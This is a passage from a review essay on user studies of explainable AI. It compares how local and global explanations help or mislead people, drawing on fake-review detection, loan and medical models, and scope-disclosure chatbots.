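Participants can learn to fool a detector without learning to predict its output, because fooling it requires much less knowledge. Suppose a linear detector adds up the weights of all the words in a review to get 0.3, which corresponds to a 57% probability that the review is fake. If the word "my" has a weight of 0.4, deleting it lowers the total to −0.1 and the probability to 48%, so the output flips from fake to genuine. A participant only needs to know that one weight to make this edit, but would have to estimate the sum of about a hundred weights to predict the original output. Arora and colleagues make a similar argument for using editing tasks, which can detect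 partial knowledge that simulation does not.

The simulation result also has a weakness, because the percentages cover all 30 predictions, including those from the start of the session, when participants had seen few explanations or none. If participants gradually improved, the average would hide some of the improvement. It probably didn't hide a large improvement, since nearly all the groups were within about a point and a half of each other.

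The results for the logistic regression are also discouraging. Its coefficients are the model itself, so these highlights were perfectly faithful. With them on the screen, people flipped 36.7% of the training reviews, compared with 8.2% in the control group. On the test reviews, the figures were 16.0% and 15.0%. Their edits reduced the detector's confidence by 3 points more than the control group's. The researchers call this difference significant at the 5% level in the text, but their table marks it as significant only at the 10% level, and the 95% interval, from −0.2 to 6.0, includes zero.

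### Was the global explanation better because it was global?

In the BERT results, the two local methods failed on the test reviews, and both conditions based on the student did better. This doesn't establish that global explanations teach people more than local ones do, because the two local methods seem to have failed for different reasons, only one of which has much to do with scope.

LIME didn't help even on the training reviews, when people could see the highlights. People did use them, since 67% of the first words they replaced in each review were among the 20% of words that LIME highlighted most strongly, a higher share than for any other explanation. But editing these words reduced BERT's confidence less than editing the words picked out by integrated gradients or the student. LIME apparently highlighted words that had too little effect on BERT's confidence, which is a problem of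 faithfulness. A local method that identified more influential words might have helped much more.

The results for integrated gradients fit the argument about scope more closely. People who saw them flipped significantly more training reviews than the control group, but hardly more test reviews. They could use an explanation on the review it described, but apparently learned little from it about later reviews.

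The student's highlights are harder to classify as local or global. Each word has the same coefficient in every review, which makes the explanation global, but participants saw only the coefficients of the words in one review at a time. With these highlights alone, the gain over the control group on test reviews was 7.3 percentage points in the researchers' regression (95% interval −0.8 to 15.4). The gain in confidence reduction was 5.0 points (−0.7 to 10.7). Both gains are significant only at the 10% level.

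The groups were about the same size, so a margin of roughly 8 points should also apply to differences in flips between any two explanations. By this rough calculation, the student's highlights were clearly better than LIME (by about 12 points) but not clearly better than integrated gradients (by about 6). Adding the cue words raised flips by a further 11 points, which is probably a real improvement. The logistic regression results also suggest that the cue words helped, because participants who saw its fixed coefficients as highlights, without a list, flipped almost no more test reviews than the control group.

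Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the list, which differed from the highlights in several ways. It gave people more information. It was short and stayed the same from one review to the next, so it was easier to memorise (or write down, which is hard to prevent in an online experiment). It also included words that weren't in the review, so people could see what to add as well as what to remove. In the test phase, 18.2% of insertions and 17.3% of deletions involved words from the list.

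A global explanation can name words that are missing from a review, while highlights can only mark words already there. This is partly an advantage of global scope, but a local counterfactual explanation could also suggest a word to add. A better comparison would give one group a list of the 20 words per class with the highest average attributions from integrated gradients, and another group the student model's list without highlights. If both lists worked equally well, the benefit would come from summarising many cases, whether the summary came from a surrogate or from local explanations.

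The experiment is good evidence that a short list of cues can help people manipulate a classifier they can't otherwise predict, but much weaker evidence that global explanations are generally better than local ones. Writers of fake reviews would also want the skill it measured, and Meng and colleagues point out that people can turn guidelines for spotting fakes into guidelines for writing them.

### Learning to detect fake reviews

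Earlier experiments with the same hotel reviews instead measured how well people could detect the fakes. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2019) gave groups of 80 people different kinds of help from a linear classifier that was right 87% of the time. Each person judged 20 reviews.

| Help from the classifier | People's accuracy |
|---|---|
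| None | 51.1% |
| Predicted label | 61.9% |
| Label and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Label and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| Label and a statement that the classifier is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlighted words without the label improved accuracy only slightly. Highlights and the label together improved it by more than ten points, but this doesn't mean that people understood the highlights. People who saw both followed the classifier 78.7% of the time. Together with their accuracy, this implies that they followed about 79% of its correct predictions and 74% of its incorrect ones, so they could barely tell the two apart. They did better mainly because they agreed more often with a classifier that was much better at the task than they were. Following it every time would have given them 87% accuracy.

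Lai and Tan also highlighted words at random. People who saw these highlights followed the classifier 73.4% of the time, less often than people who saw the real highlights but significantly more often than people who saw only the label. People also followed the classifier more when they were told it was 50% accurate, which is no better than tossing a coin, than when they were told nothing about its accuracy. This effect largely disappeared when the researchers added that 50% accuracy meant being correct 5 out of 10 times.

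Lai and colleagues wanted people to learn the patterns in advance, so in 2020 they gave them a tutorial and then tested them without any help. Some participants read general guidelines, such as that fake reviews use more superlatives. Others studied ten reviews with the classifier's most important words highlighted. The researchers selected these reviews at random, with SP-LIME, or with a new method that made important words recur at intervals. Another group got both guidelines and examples. Each group had 80 people.

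This is close to a comparison of global and local explanations. Accuracy was around 60% after every kind of tutorial, with no significant differences between them. Only the guidelines and the random examples led to significantly higher accuracy than no tutorial, so selecting examples with SP-LIME had no visible benefit. About 90% of the people who got both guidelines and examples said the tutorial was useful, more than in any other group, but they were no more accurate than the rest.

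The result is compatible with the success of the cue words. A person can lower a detector's confidence with one remembered word, but has to weigh many words to decide whether a review is fake. Interviews with 16 engineering students suggest that memory was a problem. All four who had only the guidelines said there were too many to remember. Of the 12 who saw examples, seven relied on memorising or matching words, and all 12 were confused about why particular words counted as signs of a fake. One summed up the lesson as "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive."

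In another experiment, the researchers compared highlights from a linear classifier with two kinds from BERT, shown to people as they judged reviews. BERT was more accurate than the linear classifier (90.9% against 86.3%), but people detected more fakes with the linear classifier's highlights than with LIME's explanations of BERT. They did worst with highlights based on BERT's attention weights, which don't indicate whether a word suggests a genuine or a fake review. The advantage over LIME agrees with Arora and colleagues' results for the linear student, although the linear classifier here was a separate detector that didn't imitate BERT. In both cases, the linear model's highlights may have been more useful because a given word always points to the same verdict. LIME may also explain BERT poorly.

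### Explanations based on readers' own beliefs

Participants who can't understand why "Chicago" is suspicious might prefer an explanation that uses reasons they already accept. For *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten people about how they recognise fake product reviews. The interviewees tended to trust short reviews in plain language that mentioned both good and bad points, and distrusted long, detailed or promotional ones. The researchers wrote these cues into instructions for ChatGPT, which classified reviews and explained each classification in everyday language.

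They showed 166 online shoppers six reviews, each with one of these written explanations and a version with highlighted words from another classifier. Participants compared the two on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (written explanation much better). They preferred the written explanations on every measure, with averages of 1.31 for understandability, 1.22 for trust and 1.20 for help with the decision. The ratings were so highly correlated that the questionnaire hardly separated satisfaction, understanding and trust, so these are probably not separate successes.

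Naveed and colleagues didn't test whether people detected more fakes, and they acknowledge that they didn't assess the explanations' faithfulness. ChatGPT had classified all six reviews correctly, so the experiment doesn't show how persuasive the explanations would be when the classification was wrong. The two kinds of explanation differed in format and in the underlying classifier, but both were local, so comparing them doesn't show how local and global explanations differ.

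The study shows a risk in giving readers the reasons they expect. Arora and colleagues chose fake reviews because people's beliefs about them are so unreliable, and the written explanations started from those beliefs. In the Chicago collection, concrete detail about the hotel is a sign of a genuine review, so an explanation based on the idea that detail is suspicious would have misled readers, even if they found it clear.

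## Reading more into an explanation than it says

An accurate explanation can still mislead people who use it for something it doesn't cover. They might take one applicant's feature weights as the model's general rule. With the loan classifier, this could lead someone to advise a low earner to take out a loan before applying, even though an existing loan would reduce that applicant's score. People can also make the reverse error and treat a general description of the model as an account of one case.

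### Four accurate explanations of two simple models

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested whether 200 people in the UK could tell what an explanation leaves out. They trained a logistic regression and a decision tree on medical records to predict who has a high risk of diabetes. The regression used seven features, such as glucose level and body mass index (BMI), and was 81% accurate. The tree used three and was 77% accurate. Both models are simple enough to read directly, so the researchers could make sure every explanation was faithful.

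Each participant worked with one model (101 had the regression and 99 the tree) and saw four explanations in random order:

- feature importance, a global bar chart of how much the model relies on each feature, with no indication of direction;
- model architecture, also global, which was the regression's equation and coefficients or a diagram of the tree;
- a decision surface, a local chart of how one person's prediction would change with two of the features while the others stayed the same;
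- a counterfactual, a local explanation which might state that the model would have predicted a low risk if the person's glucose level had been 150 and their BMI 29.

The researchers presented each explanation as belonging to a different model, disease and patient, so that people couldn't combine what they learned.

With each explanation, people judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One was about information in the explanation. The other was about something the explanation left unspecified, so the right answer was always "cannot infer". For the decision surface, for example, the second statement was that BMI and glucose were the most influential of the seven features for this person. The chart can't show this because it contains only two features, which the researchers picked at random from those the model used.

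| Explanation | Scope | Correct on stated information | Correct on unspecified information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | Local | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | Global | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | Local | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | Global | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model. Someone guessing at random among the three answers would be right a third of the time, so people did worse than chance with three of the four explanations.

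Part of the reason may be that people dislike answering "cannot infer". On average, they chose it for only 1.9 of the eight statements, although it was correct for four. Together with the table, this implies that they chose it for about 28% of the statements on unspecified information and 19% of those on stated information, so they could barely distinguish the two.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations which are easier to understand are also more misleading. The evidence is weaker than the title suggests, because only the counterfactual's score on unspecified information stands out statistically. Model architecture was the hardest explanation to understand, but people weren't significantly better at recognising its limits than those of feature importance. People may also answer "cannot infer" because an explanation confuses them, which would make it look less misleading than it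 is. People who did better on stated information did not do significantly better or worse on unspecified information.

Some wrong answers may also have come from medical knowledge. One statement about the feature importance chart was that a higher BMI and insulin level would increase the predicted risk of diabetes. The chart doesn't show whether a higher value raises or lowers the predicted risk, but anyone who has heard that diabetes is linked to being overweight might answer "true" without misreading the chart. Using medical knowledge to guess what a model does is sensible, but it would fail if the model had learned something unexpected.

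### Confidence in wrong answers

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. The average was 72 for stated information and 67 for unspecified information. If we read these ratings as percentages, people were overconfident by about 8 points on stated and 39 points on unspecified information.

With all four explanations, people who were right about the stated information were more confident than people who were wrong. For unspecified information, this was not true of any of them:

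| Explanation | Was confidence lower for unspecified than for stated information? | Who was more confident about unspecified information? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importance | No significant difference | People who were wrong (p < 0.001) |
| Model architecture | Yes (p < 0.001) | People who were wrong (p = 0.03) |
| Decision surface | Yes (p < 0.001) | No significant difference |
| Counterfactual | Yes (p = 0.04) | No significant difference |

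Feature importance had the worst combination of error and confidence. About four in five people drew a conclusion that the chart didn't support, and they were about as confident in it as in what the chart did show. The people who got it wrong were also more confident than those who got it right.

Both explanations with this reversed pattern were global. Perhaps people assume that an explanation of the whole model leaves nothing out, but the experiment didn't test this. People rated feature importance fairly easy to understand and model architecture by far the hardest of the four, so ease of understanding doesn't seem to be the cause.

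Whether people's confidence matches their performance may also depend on the method. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), people who felt confident with SHAP tended to do well on the test, but confidence with LIME was unrelated to scores.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002, the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil coined the term "illusion of explanatory depth" for a common form of overconfidence, in which people think they understand how a bicycle or a rainbow works, then lower their estimate after trying to explain it. The illusion is stronger for knowledge of how things work than for facts, such as the names of capitals, or procedures, such as baking. One suggested reason is that people who can name a system's parts feel they understand how those parts work together. Another is that it's hard to know what a complete explanation would include,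 whereas people notice at once when they can't name a capital.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) argues that Shapley values encourage this illusion. A reader who learns which features the model uses and how they affected a few predictions may then feel able to explain all of its predictions. But the values hide interactions between features, so a feature that strongly affected those few predictions may have little effect on the next.

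To test this, the researchers asked people without technical training to imagine they were private lenders on a crowd-lending website. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests with the predicted risk of default for each, and each cell was shaded according to its Shapley value. The model was a random forest of 100 decision trees that used seven features. The researchers guided 40 people through the study in person and then ran it online with 107 crowd workers. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers had examined it.

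The participants had 16 local explanations, many more than a rejected applicant would get, and still overestimated what they had learned about the model. But a lower rating doesn't always mean someone has discovered a mistake. In *Better Together?* (2024), most novices rated their understanding the same before and after they saw explanations, but said in conversation that it had improved. They had noticed how much more there was to know and were judging themselves by a stricter standard. A test could also lead readers to judge themselves more strictly. This may make them more cautious, which is useful, but it doesn't show them which of their beliefs about the model are false.

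### How readers fill the gaps

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied how such beliefs arise by interviewing nine people who had applied for credit cards but had no training in machine learning. The interviewees learned about Alex, an applicant who wanted a higher credit limit. A neural network using six features had scored him 31, and he needed 50. The interviewees studied three local explanations of this score, one at a time: a chart of Shapley values, a counterfactual and a set of ICE plots.

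An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot shows how one applicant's score would change if one feature varied and the others stayed fixed. In the loan classifier's ICE plots, having an existing loan raises a high earner's score from 0.7 to 0.9 and lowers a low earner's from 0.4 to 0.2. The partial dependence plot for this feature was flat because it averages every applicant's ICE line, and the increases and decreases cancel out.

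The interviewers asked four questions for each explanation, and no single explanation could answer them all. The table shows how many of the nine interviewees drew a conclusion that the explanation didn't support.

| Question | Shapley values | Counterfactual | ICE plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features had the biggest impact on the score? | (answerable) | 7 | 9 |
| Did this feature's current value count for or against Alex? | (answerable) | 4 | 6 |
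| Would the score rise or fall if this feature increased? | 4 | 1 | (answerable) |
| What could Alex change to score 50? | 3 | (answerable) | (answerable) |

The interviewees usually understood what an explanation showed. When they needed information it didn't show, they usually made an assumption about how the explanation worked and derived an answer from that assumption, rather than concluding that the information was missing.

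One interviewee reasoned that Alex should increase any feature with a negative Shapley value, because it must be too low. Suppose a model gives the highest scores to people who have had three loans, and lower scores to people who have had more or fewer. An applicant with no past loans and one with eight could both have a Shapley value of −10 for this feature, but only the first would benefit from taking out a loan.

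All nine interviewees judged a feature's importance by the slope or shape of its ICE curve. That curve shows how the prediction would change if the applicant's own value changed, whereas a Shapley value depends on how the applicant compares with other applicants. An applicant with an average record of paying on time could therefore have a steep curve for that feature and a Shapley value of about zero.

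These are mostly errors about what kind of information an explanation contains. Xuan and colleagues also call this its scope, but an interviewee who misread Alex's ICE plot was still thinking about Alex. They tested scope in the narrower sense, the set of inputs for which an explanation holds, by asking interviewees to predict a second applicant's score. All nine assumed that Alex's ICE curves would also apply to this person. Asking for a prediction made this mistake more likely, since people who have to make one will naturally use whatever information they have.

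The researchers call such explanations "leaky", a term they adapted from software development. An explanation is leaky when people can't tell whether a conclusion follows from it without knowing details of the method that the display hides.

### A warning, a second explanation or a different display?

More information did not always correct these misreadings. The interviewees next saw all three explanations side by side, which together contained the answer to every question, but many still relied on the one they found most intuitive. One person had inferred importance from the ICE plots and took the Shapley chart's apparent agreement as proof that the plots could be read that way. The interviewees then used a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. This helped them to find information, but their misreadings often persisted, because the chatbot never told them why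 the first explanation couldn't be used to answer the question.

The researchers therefore built the Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that first checks whether the explanation on the screen can answer the user's question. If it can't, the chatbot tells the user why (the researchers call this scope disclosure) and then shows an explanation that can. They tested it online with 316 people in six groups of 51 to 54. Half the groups had Shapley charts and half had ICE plots. For each chart type, one group had only the chart and a short note about what it shows, one had a chatbot that gave only scope disclosure, and one had the full Navigator.

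Everyone first studied the explanations of two sample applicants, and the chatbot groups had to ask at least five questions about each. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without a chatbot. For six of these questions, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people gave that answer.

| Explanation | Chart only | With scope disclosure | With disclosure and a second explanation |
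|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE plots | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People who had used the full Navigator also did better on the other four questions, where simply answering "cannot tell" more often would have lowered their accuracy. They answered 80.4% of those correctly with Shapley values, compared with 67.6% for people who had only the chart, and the gain with ICE plots was similar (13.4 points). Their improvement on these six questions therefore apparently came from learning to distinguish what the chart shows from what it doesn't.

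The comparison with the chart-only groups probably exaggerates the effect of the warning. The chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study. The researchers also told these groups, before they used the chatbot, to find out what the chart can and cannot show, and suggested questions about its limits. The chart-only groups had no such exercise, and might have improved if they had.

Comparing the two chatbot groups is fairer, because they had the same instructions and took about the same time. Adding a second explanation to the warning raised scores by 16 points for Shapley values and 26 for ICE plots. However, no online group got a second explanation without a warning, so the evidence that more information isn't enough by itself comes from the nine interviews. The researchers tested people immediately afterwards. Even with the full Navigator, people missed more than a third of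 the unanswerable questions.

A general note is unlikely to work as well as the chatbot's warnings. In the 2023 and 2026 experiments, every explanation came with a short description of what it showed, and most people still misunderstood its limits. The chatbot's warnings addressed the question a user had just asked. A general note would have to anticipate every such question, and few people would read a list that long.

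Warnings can also lower users' opinion of an explanation. With Shapley values, people who got scope disclosure alone rated the chart as less detailed than people who had only the chart, even though they understood its limits better. The full Navigator removed this disadvantage. Ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand didn't differ significantly between the groups, so a designer relying on them would not have noticed that people had misread the explanations.

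A different display might prevent some of these errors. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) reports preliminary results from 400 people in France who were asked to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan. One group of 100 got no explanation, and the other three groups got a points table, Shapley values or counterfactuals. The points table was a global explanation that gave the number of points for each feature and the total needed for approval. People rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that they could change their application to get the loan, and that they could predict the algorithm's output for another application. They then answered two questions testing each ability.

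| Explanation | Belief that they could get the loan | Right answers about what to change (out of 2) | Belief that they could predict other outputs | Right predictions (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.97 | 0.49 | 3.93 | 0.78 |
| Points table | 4.84 | 1.36 | 5.02 | 1.22 |
| Shapley values | 4.46 | 0.55 | 4.31 | 0.80 |
| Counterfactuals | 4.86 | 1.05 | 4.36 | 0.56 |

Shapley values made people more confident on both points but hardly changed their scores. The values did help people say whether a feature had counted for or against the application, which is what Shapley values show. Counterfactuals helped people choose what to change. They also made people feel better able to predict, but their predictions were worse than with no explanation. John-Mathews suggests that the counterfactuals, which covered only the amount and length of the loan, distracted people from the other features.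 This seems plausible because the prediction questions were about two of those other features.

The points table improved both beliefs and both scores. People could safely apply it to other cases because it held for every applicant. But its points were the coefficients of a logistic regression, while the other two explanations described a neural network. The two models performed about equally well on the bank data, so a bank in this position could use the simpler logistic regression and avoid the problem. This wouldn't work for the loan classifier, because a table with a fixed number of points for each feature can't show that an existing loan helps some applicants and hurts others. For such a model, the best-tested remedy is a specific correction followed by an explanation that answers the reader's question.

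## What a fuller explanation costs the reader

The remedies that corrected the most misreadings also gave people more to read and took them longer. A global explanation usually does the same, because it has to cover every case and not just one.

A global explanation can be shorter than a local one. The global rule for the spam filter, that it flags messages from strangers if they contain two or more links, fits in a sentence. A Shapley chart for one loan applicant would need 30 bars if the bank used 30 features. When people make more mistakes with a long global explanation than with a short local one, the cause may be its length rather than its scope.

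### One path or the whole tree

In *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree*, Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues (2023) compared local and global explanations of a model that predicts coronary heart disease. They used 2,669 patient records that show whether each person developed the disease within ten years. From these they trained four small decision trees, each for one sex and a limited age range. A decision tree is a branching series of questions about a patient, and each path through it ends in a prediction of high or low risk.

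The local explanation described one patient's path. In the paper's example, Mr Bender was at high risk because his BMI wasn't healthy and he drank more than 124.5 ml of alcohol a day, even though he wasn't a heavy smoker and his cholesterol wasn't high. The global explanation listed all four paths to high risk and added that Mr Bender followed the fourth, so it was longer and contained the local explanation.

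Each kind of explanation had an easy and a hard version. The easy trees had six end points and the hard ones nine or ten. The hard explanations also used "even if" to introduce facts that people wouldn't expect to go with the prediction, such as a healthy BMI in a high-risk patient. A fifth display, based on the same tree as the easy local explanation, was a plain list of the features with positive SHAP values.

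The researchers recruited 50 people online and excluded one who had rushed. Four in five of the rest were 30 or younger, so few had much personal reason to care about heart disease. Everyone saw all five displays. For each display, they ticked which of 11 features they expected to influence the prediction. They then saw the prediction and explanation, and ticked again. The error is the share of the 11 features that a person got wrong the second time, by ticking an irrelevant one or leaving out a relevant one. People also rated their agreement with three statements, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 1 (strongly agree).

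| Measure | SHAP list | Local, easy | Local, hard | Global, easy | Global, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in choosing features | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| "I completely understand why the AI made this prediction" | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| "I understand how the model would behave for another patient" | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| "The explanation is longer than it needs to be" | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

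On average, people got less than one feature wrong with the easy local explanation and more than three wrong with the hard global one. They made significantly more errors with global explanations than with local ones, and with hard versions than with easy ones. The two ratings of understanding hardly changed. Errors with the SHAP list didn't differ significantly from errors with the easy local explanation (p = 0.11), but everyone saw the list first, before they had any practice.

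Sivaprasad and colleagues didn't use a workload questionnaire such as NASA-TLX, so their closest measure of perceived effort is how participants rated the explanations' length. Participants noticed that the global explanations were longer, but their average rating was close to the midpoint between agreeing and disagreeing that the explanations were too long.

### What counted as a mistake

The scoring probably exaggerates the difference between local and global explanations. For a local explanation, the right answer was the set of features on the patient's path. For a global explanation, it was every feature in the tree, although the question was about what had influenced the prediction for this patient. Someone who read that Mr Bender followed the fourth rule could sensibly have ticked only the features in that rule. The researchers would have marked this answer wrong because it omits HDL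 cholesterol, which appears only in the third rule.

A longer list of right answers also gives people more to leave out. This doesn't explain the whole difference, because the paper's counts of mistakes imply that people also missed a larger share of the relevant features with global explanations. They missed about 25% with the easy global explanation and at most 16% with the easy local one. With the hard versions, they missed at least 35% with the global explanation and at most 27% with the local one.

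The treatment of gender is odder. Each tree covered only one sex, so it couldn't use gender to tell patients apart. But the researchers counted gender as a right answer for the path explanations, whose headings mentioned it, and as a wrong answer for the SHAP list, even though that list described one of the same trees. Without gender, the errors in the table would be about 0.06 and 0.12 for the local explanations and 0.16 and 0.28 for the global ones, so the pattern would still hold.

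Comparing the easy and hard local explanations avoids the first problem, because both were scored the same way. Errors nearly doubled in the hard version, but it had a bigger tree and a different patient as well as the "even if" clauses. Around half or more of the participants left out the features in those clauses. This is understandable, since a reader told that Mr Bender is at high risk even though he isn't a heavy smoker might well conclude that smoking had nothing to do with his prediction. Better wording might have prevented many of these errors without shortening the explanation.

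### Preferring what they didn't fully understand

Sivaprasad and colleagues also used a clustering program to sort participants into three groups by their ratings and scores. One group of 11 people rated local explanations highest for completeness and understanding, while the other two, of 22 and 16 people, rated global ones highest. All three groups made more mistakes with global explanations. The researchers conclude that most people prefer global explanations, including many who don't fully understand them.

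The evidence for a majority preference is weak. A program that sorts people by their ratings will produce groups with different ratings, so testing those ratings for differences afterwards is circular. Even then, only the 11 people who favoured local explanations showed a preference that met the researchers' strictest threshold. Across all 49 participants, ratings of understanding didn't differ significantly between local and global explanations, and the researchers never asked anyone to choose between the two.

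People were almost as likely to say that they knew how the model would treat another patient after reading one path (0.71) as after reading all the paths to high risk (0.72). One path gives little information about patients who follow a different one, so this looks like the overconfidence that Xuan and colleagues found. Sivaprasad and colleagues didn't ask people to predict another patient's risk, the task where a global explanation should help most, so their experiment measured the drawbacks of the longer explanation better than its benefits.

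### More detail with the same scope

Other researchers have varied how much information an explanation gives without switching between local and global explanations. Linder and colleagues (2021) had people judge news statements with the help of a fact-checking system and learn to predict its output. More detailed explanations helped people understand the system but took more time and attention. *An Evaluation of the Human Interpretability of Explanation* describes an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, using a model of house prices, in which people found longer explanations harder to simulate accurately. It also cites research in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret. Extra detail can evidently help or hurt, and the length of an explanation doesn't predict which it will do.

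Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, tried to measure more precisely how much effort a fuller explanation takes to read. They used generalised additive models (GAMs), which draw one curve for each feature to show how it affects the output, then add up the effects. A GAM is a global explanation of itself, since the same curves apply to every case. It can be accurate, but a page of wavy curves is hard to take in. A sparse linear model is easier to read because it gives one weight to each of a few features, but it is usually less accurate.

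The researchers assume that people read a curve in sections, which they call visual chunks, and that a new section starts wherever the curve changes direction. A curve with three peaks or troughs therefore has four chunks. The load of a whole display is proportional to:

C + αL + βB

C is the total number of chunks in the curves, L is the number of straight-line graphs, and B is the number of features shown as bars. The weights α and β allow for a straight line or a bar taking more or less effort than a chunk of a curve. Abdul and colleagues estimated the weights from how long people needed to read charts to memorise them.

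Suppose a GAM for heart disease has an age curve with three turning points, a BMI curve with one, and a straight line for blood pressure. If a straight line and a bar each count as one chunk, the load is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. COGAM simplifies such a model by smoothing, straightening or removing curves. It might smooth the age curve to one turning point and show blood pressure as a bar, for a load of 5. Showing all three features as bars would lower the load to 3. But if very thin and very heavy people are both at high risk, a single bar for BMI can't show that, so the curve is worth the extra chunk.

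After simulations on four datasets, Abdul and colleagues picked versions of COGAM that balanced load and accuracy well, then compared them with a full GAM and a sparse linear model in a study of 398 people. According to NUS Computing's *Human-centred explainable AI*, the study measured the load participants experienced and how well they remembered the explanations and applied them to new cases. Abdul and colleagues report that COGAM can reduce load without losing accuracy, or increase accuracy without adding load. *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots* (Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues, 2024) later examined how similar features of the curves, including the number of peaks and troughs, relate to perceived load.

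Abdul and colleagues used only global displays, so their results can't show whether local explanations are easier, but they do suggest that a designer can make a global explanation much less demanding before giving up on it. However, the formula counts only what is on the chart, so anything left out adds nothing to the load. The additive surrogate for the loan classifier would have a tiny load because it leaves out existing loans, and the same omission makes it misleading for high earners who don't have one.

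### Satisfying, trusted and slower

Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Explainable AI for Text Classification* that people find global explanations more satisfying and trustworthy than local ones but less practical. The classifier they explained judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, and was right 86% of the time. Two of the explanations were global surrogates, a logistic regression shown as a list of words and a decision tree shown as rules. The local explanations were LIME, which also listed words, and anchors.

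The 42 participants classified eight reviews, half of them with an explanation as a hint. They then rated all four explanations of another review from 1 to 5. For a final review, they chose the explanation they trusted most.

| Explanation | Scope | Format | Average satisfaction | Times chosen as most trusted (of 39) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Global | Words | 3.04 | 27 |
| Decision tree | Global | Rules | 2.96 | 9 |
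| Anchors | Group of cases | Rules | 2.62 | 1 |
| LIME | Local | Words | 2.55 | 2 |

Satisfaction did vary with scope here, in both formats. But even the highest-rated explanations only reached the middle of the scale, and people's reasons had little to do with faithfulness. They liked words that seemed to belong in a film review. They were almost equally satisfied with the logistic regression and the decision tree, although the regression reproduced at least 99% of the classifier's outputs and the tree only 76% to 88%, depending on how many words it could use.

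The claim that global explanations are less practical rests on response times, which Cesarini and colleagues treat as a measure of usefulness. Rules generally made people faster, especially anchors but also the global rules from the decision tree. Lists of words generally made people slower, though this was less clear for LIME than for the logistic regression. Format therefore seems to have mattered more than scope. The rules also told people which answer to choose, so someone could answer quickly by following a rule without reading the review. The paper doesn't report whether people's answers were right.

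A Maastricht study, *Comparing User Perception of Explanations Developed with XAI Methods* (Aechtner, Cabrera and colleagues, 2022), also found that people's preferences didn't depend on whether an explanation was local or global. The researchers had expected people new to AI to prefer local explanations because they thought these would be less overwhelming. They surveyed 60 students, 36 of them novices, about a fictional applicant with high entrance exam scores but poor grades. The students saw a LIME chart, a local and a global SHAP chart, and a partial dependence plot, and rated each from 1 to 7 on qualities such as usefulness and satisfaction.

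The partial dependence plot, a global explanation, was the most popular overall among the students surveyed, followed by LIME, with both SHAP charts last. Aechtner and colleagues report in their slides that novices liked the partial dependence plot but not the global SHAP chart, while experts liked both. If global scope overwhelmed novices, they should have disliked both global charts. They may have found the partial dependence plot easier because it is a single line. The survey measured only popularity and didn't test the students' understanding.

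### Can readers check the evidence themselves?

In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) suggest that researchers disagree about adding global explanations to local ones because their value depends on the type of data. They think global explanations are worth the effort when a model uses tables of data to predict, for example, whether someone will reoffend, because a reader can't see how the data lead to the prediction. With text or images, people can look at the evidence and judge for themselves, so a global explanation only adds work.

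The idea is sensible, but Ziadeh and Knoche's survey supports it with only four studies, and they don't fit it very well. Of the two favourable studies, the one by Dodge and colleagues measured fairness ratings and showed each person either a local or a global explanation, so it didn't test adding one to the other. The survey cites the second, by Wang and Yin, elsewhere as evidence that a global chart of feature importance had no effect. Ziadeh and Knoche say the two unfavourable studies involved predictions from text or similar material, but their own table lists one of them, by Ahn and colleagues, as using tabular data, where global explanations are supposed to help.

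*Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), the remaining study, did use text. In it, 240 crowd workers acted as moderators of online comments. They chose keywords to mark where a classifier could be trusted, instead of judging comments one by one. If a comment contained one of the keywords and the classifier considered it toxic, the system would report it. Participants could search for a word and see how the classifier handled the comments that contained it. The researchers varied whether participants also saw the predicted labels, local explanations of individual predictions and a global overview of the model.

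The workers' keywords made the classifier's reports more precise, meaning that a larger share of the reported comments were toxic. Combining the keywords with the classifier worked better than using either alone when the classifier was trained on comments from the same community. When it was trained on different data, the combination was still better than the classifier alone, but not better than keyword rules alone.

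Ziadeh and Knoche count the study by Lai and colleagues as a case where global explanations added to the workload without improving performance. Lai and colleagues, however, found that explanations helped people identify good keywords more efficiently, and they report weak evidence that explanations also improved the experience. This makes sense because the words a classifier relies on are obvious candidates for keywords, so seeing them saves readers some work on the task and offsets some of the effort of reading the explanation.

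The moderation task also shows why the type of data is a poor guide to what people can check. A moderator can read and judge any one comment, but she can't read every future comment that her keyword will catch. Hotel reviews are also text, but most people can't identify fake ones by reading them, and a global list of cue words helped Arora and colleagues' participants most. This result fits the idea that global explanations help when people can't verify an output, but contradicts the rule that they are unnecessary for text.

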